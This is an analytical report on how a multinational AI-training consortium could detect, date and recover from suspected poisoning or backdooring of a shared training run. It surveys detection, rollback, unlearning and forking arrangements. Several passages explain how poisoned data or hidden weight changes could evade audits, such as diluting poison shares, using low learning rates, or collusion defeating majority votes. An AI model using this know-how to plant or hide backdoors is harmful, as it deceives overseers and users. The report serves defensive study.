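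The team tested this by fine-tuning four models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. In most of them, checking the final layer alone revealed the attack when 10% of a batch was poisoned, the lowest share tested. In Llama-3.2-1B it did so only at 50%, but checking a few more layers revealed attacks with smaller poisoned shares. When the trainer also hid three poisoned steps before the one it reported, the distance was more than three times as large as with one poisoned step.

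A consortium would have a much fainter signal to detect. In a batch of 4 million tokens, for example, one of Souly's poisoned documents would make up about 0.04%, less than 1/200 of the lowest share in this experiment. The method also assumes that the trainer and auditor use identical hardware, and it became less accurate when the auditor checked several steps at once.

#### Giving several members the same work

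Consortium members have their own machines, so they could also repeat the same training separately and compare the results. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, give the same short stretch of training to several servers and compare the resulting models. Honest servers should return similar models, while servers that planted different backdoors should differ from the honest ones and from each other, so nobody has to know in advance what a backdoor looks like.

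The procedure measures the distance between every pair of returned models and assumes that the tightest cluster of distances comes from honest pairs. A statistical test then checks whether the distances from the suspect server's model to the others belong to that cluster. Comparing raw weights is risky because a server can plant its backdoor with a very low learning rate and keep its model close to the starting point. The team therefore compared the models' behavior on a set of altered inputs.

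It ran 15 trials, each with eight honest and eight malicious servers, and classified 239 of the 240 servers correctly (99.6%). The one error was an honest server misclassified as malicious. When the stretch started from a model that already had a backdoor, the method didn't classify honest servers as malicious because of it. This would protect an innocent member that takes over a run after somebody else has tampered with it, but a clean result for one stretch doesn't show whether the checkpoint it started from was clean.

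Most of these models were image classifiers. The team also got the right answer in a five-server test on a language model that sorts news stories. However, the team's preferred way of comparing behaviour works only for classifiers, and it knew of no equivalent for models that generate text. The statistical test needed about six honest servers, more than a consortium of four can supply if each member provides one. A different test worked with five, though the team calls its threshold arbitrary.

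The worst case is again a single bad step. If the members replicate m stretches of k steps each from a run of T steps, they catch it with probability m · k/T. In the illustrative run, replicating 1% of the training on the other three members' machines would cost about $30 million and give a 1% chance of catching one bad step. But Jia and colleagues point out that models can forget a backdoor that nobody reinforces, so an attacker may need more than one step. They assume that the malicious servers don't collude.

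#### Checking while the run continues

Training Witnesses is the closest of these methods to the five-step check described above. It records every update in a signed chain and reruns about 1% of them at random. Liu and Sharma tested it on language models of 100 million to 2.02 billion parameters. For the largest, which ran on two processors, it lengthened training by at most 19% and increased memory use by at most 11%. If training time grew by the same 19% in the illustrative 100-day run, which nobody has shown, the check could add 19 days and $190 million.

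That still takes little computation compared with a full cryptographic proof of training. Liu and Sharma cite an earlier system that needed up to a second per update for a model with only 10 million parameters, and they consider such methods usually too slow to be practical.

To save time, the system compresses each weight matrix by multiplying it by a fixed random matrix Q, then records a fingerprint of the result. A change δ to a row of weights does not affect the fingerprint if δQ = 0, but Liu and Sharma prove that such a change must alter more weights in that row than Q has columns. On a checked step, the system also compares one randomly chosen weight, which may be one of the altered ones.

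The guarantee is therefore weaker than the simple formula suggests. If a hidden change must alter at least a share g of the weights, the guaranteed chance of catching one false step is about q · g rather than q, and the bound on the chance of escaping detection after k false steps is roughly (1 − q · g)^k. In the worst case, g is tiny. The experimental results were much more encouraging. With 1% of steps checked, the system caught nearly all attempts to add, remove or swap data at doses that earlier research had found effective. In a separate test on a 100-million-parameter model, optimising against the fingerprint did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour without being detected.

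The bigger difficulty for a consortium is the attester, the program that draws the lottery and signs the record. In the practical version, it runs on the trainer's own machines, and its makers scramble its code so that the trainer can't copy, forge or alter it. They assume that this protection holds. They did not carry out a full professional audit, but an AI coding agent given eight hours failed to produce a convincing false record. That test offers little reassurance against a government that owns the building, the machines and the network. The members could replace the scrambled program with a cryptographic proof that the attester ran correctly, which would be slower, or run the attester on hardware that they guard together.

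The members would also need a rule for restarts. The guarantee assumes that each run gets one attempt, because a host that could abort and start again could repeat the lottery until it selected no false steps. But large runs often stop for innocent reasons, so the rule would have to let the host resume after a genuine crash without repeating the lottery.

### Latest, candidate and verified checkpoints

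A rerun can also fail for an innocent reason. A faulty chip sometimes returns a wrong number without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Later checkpoints can inherit the damage, and matching hashes can't reveal it. *SCOUT* (Wang, 2026) describes a system that looks for such faults during training and decides which checkpoints are safe to restart from.

SCOUT uses redundancy that large training runs usually already have. To train faster, engineers give several groups of processors the same part of the model and different data. Periodically, SCOUT gives matching processors the same input and the same random numbers, has each run the same layer, and compares short signatures of the results. If more than half agree, it flags the others as faulty. With only two processors, it can detect a disagreement but can't tell which one is wrong.

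For mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text to only some of their many subnetworks, the calculations vary so much that one test isn't enough. SCOUT works through a whole cycle of tests and keeps three kinds of checkpoint:

- The latest checkpoint is the newest complete copy in memory.
- The candidate is a copy that SCOUT saved to disk after a clean cycle of tests.
- The verified checkpoint is an earlier candidate that has come through another full cycle since SCOUT saved it.

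The second cycle is needed because a chip may go wrong just after passing the relevant test. A checkpoint saved at the end of the cycle in which it passed would then contain the damage even though every test was clean. Ordinary dense models, which use all their weights on every piece of text, need only one accepted check.

In one trial on eight processors, SCOUT saved a candidate checkpoint at step 2 and promoted it after a clean check at step 4. When Wang injected a fault at step 5, the system went back to step 2. In other tests, it located all 344 injected numerical faults and raised no alarms in 30 fault-free runs. These were small experiments, using at most 16 processors and faults simulated in software.

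A consortium could adapt the same labels to tampering. The run's newest file would be the "latest" checkpoint. It would become a "candidate" when all four members had signed its hash, and "verified" once a further period of reruns and data review had found no problems. In the made-up run, day 60 might still have been a candidate when the alarm went off, with day 40 already verified. The members would then have a restart point that they had all accepted before anyone was accused, when agreement is much easier.

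The members could not rely on SCOUT's majority vote for verification. The vote works against random hardware faults because most processors are healthy and faulty ones fail independently, but members can coordinate. If B and C both run altered software that gives the same wrong result, the vote among the four members is tied. If D joins them, the system will flag A, the only honest member, as faulty.

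The vote doesn't catch poisoned data, even without collusion. SCOUT compares the results of processors given the same input, and healthy processors given the same poisoned document will all calculate the same poisoned update. A clean SCOUT result is therefore a reason to doubt that faulty hardware caused a mismatch, but it can't rule out poisoned data in B's pipeline.

### Dating the first bad step

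A good training record can narrow down when tampering began. If the members used a lottery throughout training to pick which steps to check, something had gone wrong by the date of the first mismatch that no hardware fault explains. It may have started earlier, because the lottery skips most steps.

Records of the data can be more precise. Liu and Sharma's system stores a fingerprint of every short sequence of tokens in each batch, so investigators who find a suspicious passage can look up the steps that used it, or show that the run never did. In the made-up dispute, this could settle whether a particular web page entered the run before or after the pipeline change. But investigators would first have to identify that page among billions, and a reworded copy would have a different fingerprint.

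Where the record is poor, the weights may hold some evidence themselves. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, subtract the weights of a trusted base model from those of a fine-tuned one:

ΔW = W(fine-tuned) − W(base)

They compare this change with reference changes, which they made by training the same base model to comply with harmful requests or by training it on harmless material such as refusals and ordinary tasks. A score between 0 and 1 measures how closely the unknown change resembles the harmful references. The method doesn't require the unknown model's training data or answers.

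Across 760 checkpoints from four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the score rose steadily with the share of harmful examples, with rank correlations of 0.986 to 0.992. When 5% of the examples were harmful, a randomly chosen harmful checkpoint had a 99.5% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen clean one. At 10%, every harmful checkpoint scored higher than every clean one. Scores varied more from run to run when the harmful share was lowest.

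An investigator could apply the same measurement to the changes between successive checkpoints, from day 0 to 20, 20 to 40 and so on, and look for the interval in which the score jumps. This would be a new use of the method, which Bao and colleagues designed to audit fine-tuned models. They tested it only on supervised fine-tuning, with models of up to 32 billion parameters. Twenty days of pretraining on general text might obscure the signal.

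The results for backdoors are also much weaker. In a separate test, the team trained models to give toxic answers when a prompt contained a trigger phrase, with poison rates from 1% to 50%. The original score ranked a backdoored checkpoint above a clean one only 23% of the time, worse than guessing. Adding reference models with the same kind of backdoor raised this to 72% on average, ranging from 56% for one model to 99% for another. In an unresolved dispute, nobody knows what kind of backdoor to use as a reference.

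The score depends mostly on the *share* of harmful examples, so an attacker who puts the same 250 documents into a larger run can expect a backdoor that is about as strong but harder to detect. In the largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned, that share was about 30,000 times smaller than the 5% at which Bao and colleagues got their near-perfect result.

If the score jumps between days 40 and 60, investigators have good reason to examine that interval first. A flat score is only weak evidence that the day-40 checkpoint is clean, particularly as some backdoors may escape every feasible test of the model. If investigators cannot date the tampering, whether to trust day 40 depends on the data and code the run had used by then. The members can review that material and rerun a sample of the training steps, or they can go back to a checkpoint that had seen less of B's data, which would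 require more retraining.

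## Retraining from the earlier checkpoint

Suppose all four members accept the day 40 checkpoint. Rolling back to it discards every later change to the weights, including any backdoor planted after day 40. Nobody has to find the backdoor first, so a rollback works even if no feasible test could detect it.

Retraining discards only the weights, though. The consortium still has the data and code from days 40 to 80, and reusing them could produce the same fault. Anything that got into the model before day 40 also survives, as do descendants such as C's synthetic dataset, which the members have to keep out of the new run.

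### Which data to use the second time

The members could retrain on exactly the same data, leave out everything B supplied, or have the members other than B rebuild its contribution from the original sources. The best choice depends on what went wrong, which they don't know.

| If the cause was | Same data again | Without B's data | B's data rebuilt by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison in B's data | The fault probably returns | Removes it | Removes it, if the others don't copy B's files |
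| A bug in B's pipeline | Returns unless someone fixes the bug | Removes it, if other members' data bypasses the pipeline | Removes it, if the others write their own code |
| A poisoned web page that B collected | Probably returns | Removes it, unless another member collected the page too | May return, because the others may collect the same page |
| A secret change to the weights | Removes it, if nobody repeats the change | Removes it, on the same condition | Removes it, on the same condition |
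| Nothing (a false alarm) | Wastes the cost of retraining | Also loses useful data | Also takes longer |

Retraining on the same data in a new order would probably not help, because the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted did not depend on a particular random seed.

Deleting only the parts of B's data that look poisoned may not remove the effects of tampering, even after retraining. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tested this approach with image classifiers in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*. They manipulated 1% of the training data, for example by adding a small white patch to some images and mislabeling them. Deleting 80% of the manipulated data and retraining from scratch was not enough to remove the effect.

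The same could easily happen with language models, where the number of poisoned documents seems to matter more than their share. Suppose B planted 1,250 poisoned documents and investigators found 1,000. The remaining 250 would be as many as Souly and colleagues needed. Examples of the trigger would help investigators find the rest. By Kaneko's argument, they could then sometimes reconstruct the trigger rule and look for documents that match it.

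Dropping all of B's data avoids the search, but how hard that data is to replace depends on what B supplied. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose a partnership in which mid-sized economies would pool computing power, researchers and data. They point out that most of the data for frontier models is public, while the most expensive data comes from expert labelling and is usually private. The others can collect web text again in weeks, but they may have nothing comparable to labels from B's own doctors and engineers.

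A consortium that drops a member's best data should expect a weaker model, or a longer run to make up for it. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public data and model recipes of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The runs were small and scored on fairly easy tests, so the ratio may not hold for a large model.

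### When going back is worth the money

When the members choose which checkpoint to return to, they have to weigh the amount of training they would repeat against the risk that the checkpoint had already been tampered with. All the figures in this calculation are illustrative.

Let p be the probability, given everything the members know on day 80, that someone tampered with the run. If someone did, there is a 10% chance that the tampering began in days 0–20, a 20% chance that it began in days 20–40, a 50% chance for days 40–60 and a 20% chance for days 60–80. The members lose $5 billion if they keep a tampered model. Training costs $10 million a day, and for now they assume that a rerun doesn't reintroduce the fault.

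If they restart from day s, and F(s) is the chance that any tampering had begun by then, the expected cost in millions of dollars is

10 × (80 − s) + p × F(s) × 5,000

The comparison excludes the $800 million they have already spent, because no choice gets it back. It also excludes the cost of the last 20 days of training, which they will pay whichever checkpoint they choose.

| Restart from | Training redone | Chance that any tampering came earlier | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected cost if p = 15% |
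|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 80 (keep the model) | None | 100% | 5,000p | 750 |
| Day 60 | $200 million | 80% | 200 + 4,000p | 800 |
| Day 40 | $400 million | 30% | 400 + 1,500p | 625 |
| Day 20 | $600 million | 10% | 600 + 500p | 675 |
| Day 0 | $800 million | 0% | 800 | 800 |

Keeping the model and returning to day 40 have the same expected cost when 5,000p = 400 + 1,500p, which gives p = 11.4%. Days 40 and 20 have the same expected cost at 20%, and days 20 and 0 at 40%. So the members should keep the model if the chance of tampering is below about 11%, return to day 40 if it is between 11% and 20%, return to day 20 between 20% and 40%, and start from scratch above 40%.

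Retraining from the day 60 checkpoint is never the best choice. It costs $200 million but removes only a fifth of the risk, because tampering most likely began between days 40 and 60. It is cheaper than keeping the model only when p is above 20%, and at those values retraining from day 40 is much cheaper than either.

The members don't have to reach a verdict on B to use these numbers, since p covers tampering by anyone, including an outsider who poisoned a web page. A and B could agree to return to day 40 while still disagreeing about who was to blame. The members also don't need to estimate p very precisely, because a mistake near the threshold costs little. If p is 12%, returning to day 40 saves only $20 million compared with keeping the model.

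#### Why honest members disagree

The $5 billion loss is much harder to agree on. A may plan to run its power grid with the model, while D wants it mainly for translation. Every threshold in the formula is inversely proportional to the loss, so doubling the loss halves them all.

| Loss from keeping a tampered model | Keep it below | Return to day 40 up to | Return to day 20 up to | Best choice if p = 15% |
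|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 29% | 50% | 100% | Keep the model |
| $5 billion | 11% | 20% | 40% | Day 40 |
| $10 billion | 6% | 10% | 20% | Day 20 |
| $20 billion | 3% | 5% | 10% | Start again |

Four members could therefore read the same audit, agree that there is a 15% chance of tampering, and want four different things, even if none of them is lying or trying to stall the project.

Each member's preference also depends on how they split the cost of retraining. Suppose A pays 10% of that cost but would bear half of the $5 billion loss. Relative to the loss, retraining is then a fifth as expensive for A as for the consortium as a whole, so A would want to abandon the day-80 checkpoint once p passed 2.3% and to start from scratch above 8%. The others might think A was being too cautious at their expense. Splitting the cost in proportion to each member's potential loss would bring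 their preferences closer, but it would also give every member a reason to understate that loss.

B's own preference is weak evidence, because it will want to keep the model whether B is innocent or guilty. If B is innocent, it knows that it planted nothing, so it will estimate a lower p than the others do.

Going back is harder to justify for larger runs. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run will cost $1.1 billion in 2026, $2.8 billion in 2027 and $6.6 billion in 2028. If the made-up run cost $6.6 billion and the loss stayed at $5 billion, the members should go back only if the chance of tampering was at least 75%. The loss would presumably grow too, since people would use a more capable model for more important work, but it might not grow as fast as the cost.

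#### If the rerun restores the fault

So far the calculation has assumed that the rerun is clean. Let r be the chance that it restores a fault that began after the restart point. The expected cost becomes

10 × (80 − s) + p × 5,000 × [F(s) + (1 − F(s)) × r]

This has the same effect on the thresholds as multiplying the loss by 1 − r. If r is 50%, the members should keep the model until p reaches 23%. If r is 80%, as it might be when they reuse all the data, the threshold rises to 57%. At p = 15%, keeping the model would then be better than spending $400 million on a rerun that will probably produce the same result.

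Dropping or rebuilding B's data to lower r also has a cost. With a perfectly clean rerun and p = 15%, returning to day 40 is only $125 million cheaper than keeping the model. That advantage disappears if B's data adds more than $125 million to the finished model's value and nobody can replace the data for less.

### What delay costs

If the members return to the day-40 checkpoint on day 80, training ends on day 140 instead of day 100. The calculation includes the cost of the machines for those extra 40 days, but not the cost of getting the model later. If each day of delay costs the members another $10 million, the thresholds double, and they should keep the model unless the chance of tampering is at least 23%.

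Whether a day of delay is worth that much depends on how fast everyone else is progressing. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well OpenAI's models predict text before the later stages of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, examines those figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5. The figures are for log-perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next token on average, so lower is better. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until the trend changed in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

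At the newer rate, OpenAI's models improve as much on this measure in 40 days as they used to in 284. A consortium that goes back to day 40 could lose progress that would have taken more than nine months at the old rate.

That is probably too pessimistic. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the METR analysis, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, the fast stretch is partly a one-off, and extrapolating from it would be a mistake. The measure is also limited because, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2,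 when most of OpenAI's progress came from post-training and reasoning models. He adds that the test set was small and that a change in how the models split up text may have distorted the comparison.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports the general direction. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed this to reasoning models. A delay therefore probably sets a consortium back further than it used to, though this evidence doesn't justify using the factor of seven directly in a rollback calculation.

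#### A later rerun may be cheaper

The same progress makes retraining cheaper. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of how quickly the computing power needed for a given performance falls. They imply that it halves every six to eight months. If it halves every eight months, the first 80 days of the illustrative run would cost $637 million to repeat on day 80, about 20% less than the original $800 million.

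A fresh start could use all of the new methods, while a run that resumes from day 40 has to keep most of the old model design. The resumed run could still use better data, which accounted for most of the gains in Patel and Han's experiments. If only a fresh start got the 20% saving, day 20 would drop out as an option, and starting from scratch would become the best choice once p passed 16%, instead of 40%. But the members might have to develop the new methods themselves, since competitors don't publish everything.

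None of this justifies leaving the machines idle, because waiting another day would save about $2 million on a fresh start but cost $10 million in idle machines.

Waiting for better evidence can be worth far more. If p is 15%, the best available choice has an expected cost of $625 million. If an investigation could establish for certain whether anyone had tampered with the model, the members would pay nothing in the 85% of cases where it was clean and $800 million for a fresh start in the rest, an average of $120 million. Certainty would therefore be worth $505 million, the cost of 50 days of idle machines. No available audit can provide certainty, and one that moves p from 15% to 14% is worth nothing, because the members would still go back to day 40. They should work out in advance which findings would change their choice, and stop waiting when no remaining test could produce one.

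### Repairs that avoid a full rerun

Since retraining is slow and expensive, researchers have looked for ways to remove a fault from a finished model. Most of these methods require information that the members of this consortium don't have.

#### Unlearning the poisoned data

Unlearning methods change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. One of the simplest is gradient ascent, which reverses the sign in the training rule so that each step makes the model worse at reproducing the unwanted examples:

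w(t+1) = w(t) + η · g(t)

*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) tested this on text-summarising models with 10% of their training data poisoned. It reports a recovery of nearly 85%, on a scale where complete retraining scores 100%, and says the method needed much less compute.

Results for other attacks are less encouraging. *Position* (2026), a paper on how loosely researchers use the word "unlearning", describes experiments by Pawelczyk and others. Existing methods often failed to remove the behaviour, even though the defenders had a set containing only poisoned examples.

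Goel and colleagues found that one method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, removed a simple image backdoor when the defenders had identified only 10% of the poisoned data, whereas retraining failed even when they had identified 80%. But the method reduced the model's general accuracy and failed completely when the manipulation swapped labels between two classes. Schoepf and Foster later improved it in *Potion* (2024), cutting the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

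The made-up run also has 20 days of training left, which could undo a repair that seemed to work. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes language models that had unlearned a set of facts and answered none of the questions about them correctly. After further training on 1,000 ordinary instructions, most of the models recovered some of the facts. The experiments did not involve backdoors, but they suggest that the members should test a repaired model again after the run ends.

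#### Resetting part of the model

In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) restored only the parts of a model that seemed to store the backdoor. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on data in which several trigger phrases came with wrong labels. They then compared its weights with those of a clean model and found the largest changes in the embedding layer, which turns tokens into numbers, and in the MLP layers, which process each token separately. They reset chosen layers to their weights from before fine-tuning and retrained them on the same data without the poison.

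Before the repair, the triggers produced the attacker's answer 90.29% of the time. Retraining all the MLP layers, which hold 65.8% of the weights, reduced this to 26.81%, and fine-tuning the whole model on clean data reduced it to 22.56%. Resetting the embedding layer alone reduced it only to 86.61%. Because the models misclassified about 20% of inputs even without a trigger, the first two repairs removed most of the backdoor's effect.

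This method is a partial rollback. It needs trusted earlier weights and data with all the poison removed. The model did not recover properly without the reset. The attack took place in fine-tuning, so the results provide little evidence about forty days of pretraining. The method would probably save only a modest amount of compute, because every document still has to pass through the whole model even when a third of its weights are frozen.

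#### Keeping members' contributions separate

Developers can also organise training from the start so that one contribution is easy to remove. In 2021 Lucas Bourtoule and others proposed SISA, which divides the data into shards, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. To remove one example, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it, starting from a checkpoint saved before the example was used.

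If each of the four members had its own shard, the consortium could remove B's data by switching off B's model. But this setup would require four models, each trained on part of the data, and the members pooled their resources to train a single strong one. SISA also doesn't help against poisoned data that nobody has identified. Goel and colleagues list it among the methods that preserve the effect of any manipulated data left in the training set.

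Federated learning also keeps contributions separate. Each participant trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the weights, which the others average into a shared model. If the other participants have stored everyone's updates, they can replay the training history without the attacker's updates.

As in any training run, they can't simply subtract the attacker's updates, which also shaped everyone's later ones. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *PDLRecover*, therefore estimate what each honest participant would have sent if the attacker had never taken part. If w̄ is the model as it was in the original run and ŵ is the recovered model at the same point, the estimate is roughly

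g(ŵ) ≈ g(w̄) + H · (ŵ − w̄)

where g is the participant's gradient and H describes how the gradient changes as the weights change. The estimates drift, so the participants periodically calculate exact updates and finish with some ordinary training. Li and colleagues also split the stored updates into encrypted-looking shares, so that no participant has to reveal its own to the others. They report that the recovered model performs about as well as a retrained one, for much less computation.

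This design is attractive for a consortium whose members distrust each other, because they can remove B's influence without finding the poison, provided they are willing to leave out everything B sent. But they would have had to choose it before training began. In the hypothetical run, B's data went into the same batches as everyone else's, so there are no separate updates from B to leave out.

#### Removing a backdoor without finding it

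Two of the researchers who proved that undetectable backdoors can exist later worked on removing them. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares removing backdoors that can't be detected to washing hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

Their starting point is an old trick for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100, so that results start again from 0 after 99, and gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add 3 and 4, the user picks a random number, say 50, and asks the program for 3 + 50 and 4 − 50. The user then asks it to add the two answers, 53 and 54, which gives 107, or 7 modulo 100. Each attempt uses the program three times, so it fails at most 45% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. An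 attacker who corrupted the answer to 3 + 4 would gain nothing, because the user never asks that question.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that similar methods can neutralise backdoors in some machine-learning models, whoever built the model and however well they hid the backdoor. Their proofs require the task's correct answers to be close to a simple mathematical function, such as a linear function, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. They also prove that no method can give such a guarantee without assuming something about the data.

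This would be ideal in a tampering dispute, because the members could clean the model without accusing anyone. But nobody has shown that the correct continuation of an ordinary sentence follows this kind of function, and Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real models. For now, a consortium that wants to remove a backdoor it can't find has to retrain from an earlier checkpoint on changed data.

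## The right to take a copy of the weights and continue alone

Members who can't settle a tampering charge may also disagree about which checkpoint to restart from. If A won't use the day 80 checkpoint and D won't pay to repeat 40 days of training, a vote leaves one of them with a model it doesn't want.

A forking right entitles a member to take a usable copy of the weights and continue alone, so A or D could leave without starting from nothing. Open-source licences grant much the same right to everybody, and some blockchains have split in two when their users disagreed, but a consortium that keeps its weights secret has to include the right in its founding agreement.

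### What counts as a usable copy

An agreement that promises each member "a copy of the model" leaves most of the important questions open.

| What the leaver takes | What this lets it do |
|---|---|
| The weights of one checkpoint | Run the model and fine-tune it |
| The training state | Resume the run where it stopped |
| The training data and its order | Finish the run as planned, and search for poison in what the model has already seen |
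| The code | Train without rebuilding the pipeline |
| Permission | Deploy the model, sell it or pass it on, within agreed limits |
| Computing power and staff | Do any of this at a useful scale |

The training state is easy to overlook. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight, so its state holds about twice as many numbers as the model. A member that leaves with only the weights can still train further, but it must rebuild those averages and may lose some progress in the meantime.

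Access to the training data will probably cause the most trouble. A departing member could collect public web text again, but the other members may not be legally able to share medical records and may not want to share expensive expert labels. A member that leaves over a tampering allegation would then have a model trained on data it can't inspect. It should at least ask for the signed hashes and for an independent reviewer to search the data on its behalf.

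The agreement should also state what a departing member may do with its copy. A could use its fork to run hospitals, but it could also give the model to its army or publish the weights. If the four members paid equal shares, the other three paid for three quarters of the model and would want a say in how A uses it. The agreement should also set how much notice a departing member must give and whether a member accused of tampering has the same right to fork as the others.

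### Licences, escrow and leaving with nothing

A licence is only permission to use the model, and the licensor can often withdraw it. When the model runs on the licensor's servers, the withdrawal takes effect at once. The Indian magazine Shaastra reports that in June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its advanced models. Somebody with a copy of the weights could have kept running them, whether or not that was legal.

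Under escrow, a third party holds a copy of the weights and releases it when a named event occurs. Software customers use this arrangement for source code, in case the supplier goes bankrupt. In a tampering dispute, the event needs to be one the third party can verify, such as the quarantine lasting more than 90 days. "B tampered with the model" would not work as a trigger, because nobody can establish it.

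A member can also withdraw without the weights, which ends its duties and future payments but leaves it without a model. In the illustrative figures, a member that did this on day 80 would have spent $200 million, its quarter of the bill, and would receive nothing in return unless the others gave a refund. Engineers can make this the only way to leave. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long and Hewa Koneputugodage, 2025) describes a way for participants to train and run a model together without any of them being able to extract it.

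Abecassis and colleagues set no terms for withdrawal, suspension or expulsion in their proposed partnership. They leave the founders to decide whether to license the models, run them centrally for members or release them openly, and assume licensing for illustration. That decision would largely determine what a departing member keeps. Open release would make a forking right unnecessary, since anyone could download the models. If the models were only run centrally, a departing member would have no copy to take. Under licensing, a member's ability to continue alone would depend on whether the licence outlasts membership.

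This gap is odd because Abecassis and colleagues warn countries against relying on foreign models for defence planning or critical infrastructure when someone else can revoke legal access. A member of their own partnership would face the same risk from its partners.

### Project Tapestry, where every member has a copy

The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry*, a plan for a shared base model that each participant adapts for itself, comes closest to a forking right in practice. Its technical website lists "the right to exit, and the ability to operate independently" among the needs the project aims to meet.

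Much of that right follows from the way the participants train. Project Tapestry (2026) describes a loop with four steps:

1. Each participant receives the whole shared base model.
2. It trains that model on its own data for hundreds or thousands of steps.
3. It sends back a weight delta, which is the difference between its trained model and the base it received.
4. A coordinator combines the deltas into a new base and sends it out again.

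If W is the current base and W(i) is participant i's version after local training, a simple form of the last step is

W(new) = W + Σ a(i) · (W(i) − W)

where a(i) is the influence that the coordinator gives to participant i. Project Tapestry's *Tapestry Consortium Training PoC*, a small prototype, can reject contributions that fall below a quality floor and can cap the influence of any one participant. These rules guard against poor work and domination, but a backdoored update could pass both.

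Each participant therefore has a complete copy of the last base it received, as well as its own version. If D left, the others couldn't take either away, as the planners intend. In the AI Alliance's workshop report, Christopher Nguyễn, the project's chief architect, says, "You can't participate and then have things yanked from you". He wants both the rules and the architecture to enforce this.

An innocent B would welcome this protection because its partners couldn't take the model away on thin evidence, but a guilty B would have it too. The members also couldn't enforce a quarantine.

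The planners want to review contributions, much as open-source maintainers do, and to roll back individual deltas when needed. Undoing the latest delta is easy, because the coordinator can repeat the sum without it. Removing an older one is harder, as in any federated learning, because later updates build on it. Either way, the coordinator can correct only the shared base. Participants' own versions would keep the delta unless their owners removed it.

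#### How far the project has got

The status page for the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* lists one completed milestone, a set of experiments that finished on 1 September 2026. Four sites in India, Australia and the United States trained shared models by exchanging only weights. When one site lost contact with another, it carried on training from the latest update it had. This shows that a participant can keep going without its peer's machines, although the cause was a dropped connection between willing partners rather than a political split.

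Rejoining a consortium may be harder than leaving it. Models that share part of their training can often still be averaged after being trained separately, and Tapestry depends on this. But halving the number of merges, with total training held constant, made the result about a third worse. A member that forked for six months and then returned might find that its model no longer combined well with the others.

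The planners expect to train a small base model from scratch by the end of 2026. A frontier-scale effort would begin in summer 2027 at the earliest, if they can find the computing power, data and money. Meanwhile they intend to build on somebody else's open-weight model, and Project Tapestry lists which one as an open question. A participant that left now would therefore take little that it couldn't download anyway. The forking right will become valuable and contentious once the participants have paid for a strong base model of their own.

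The planners also have yet to write the rules for leaving. Project Tapestry's *Work Groups* assigns decision rights and credit for contributions to a governance group, and the AI Alliance was still setting up the project's governance and legal entity in the autumn of 2026. Several questions would become urgent in a dispute:

- May the coordinator stop sending new bases to an accused participant, and who decides?
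- Does a leaver receive the newest base or keep only the one it already has?
- May the others go on using improvements that the leaver contributed?

Existing licences partly settle what a departing participant can reuse. Project Tapestry accepts code under the Apache 2.0 licence and data under a permissive data licence, so a departing participant could reuse whatever others contributed on those terms. It would not have other participants' sensitive data, which never leaves its owner.

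At its launch, the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026) described its guarantees of sovereignty as "not dependent on policy or goodwill". That fairly describes a copy that a participant already has, but the participant's access to later base models depends entirely on both.

### Forethought's proposal, where nobody can copy the model alone

Forethought, a research organisation, worries more about the opposite danger, that the most powerful member takes the model for itself. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a project to build AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The nine founding countries are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

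If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder one part, and nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders (six of the nine) agreed. Half the computing power would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries, with kill switches that all nine governments could use. The project itself would own the models.

No founder could fork alone under these rules, and a country that left would have trouble building a replacement. The draft treaty lets countries outside the project keep trading in AI products only if they haven't tried to train models above 10²⁷ operations without permission, and it lists the ability to buy frontier chips as a benefit of membership. A country that left could keep trading in AI products if it gave up frontier training, but the reason for forking is usually to continue that training.

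The countries with enough votes to release the weights may not be the ones with enough keys to decrypt them. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Forethought's summary requires two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the founders for major decisions, including the release of weights, but the draft treaty mentions only the votes. On the raw equity figures, the United States could reach two thirds with 14.7 percentage points from countries that joined later, even if every other founder objected. Those founders could then refuse to use their keys. Conversely, six of the smaller founders could decrypt the weights without the United States, though they would hold less than 15% of the equity.

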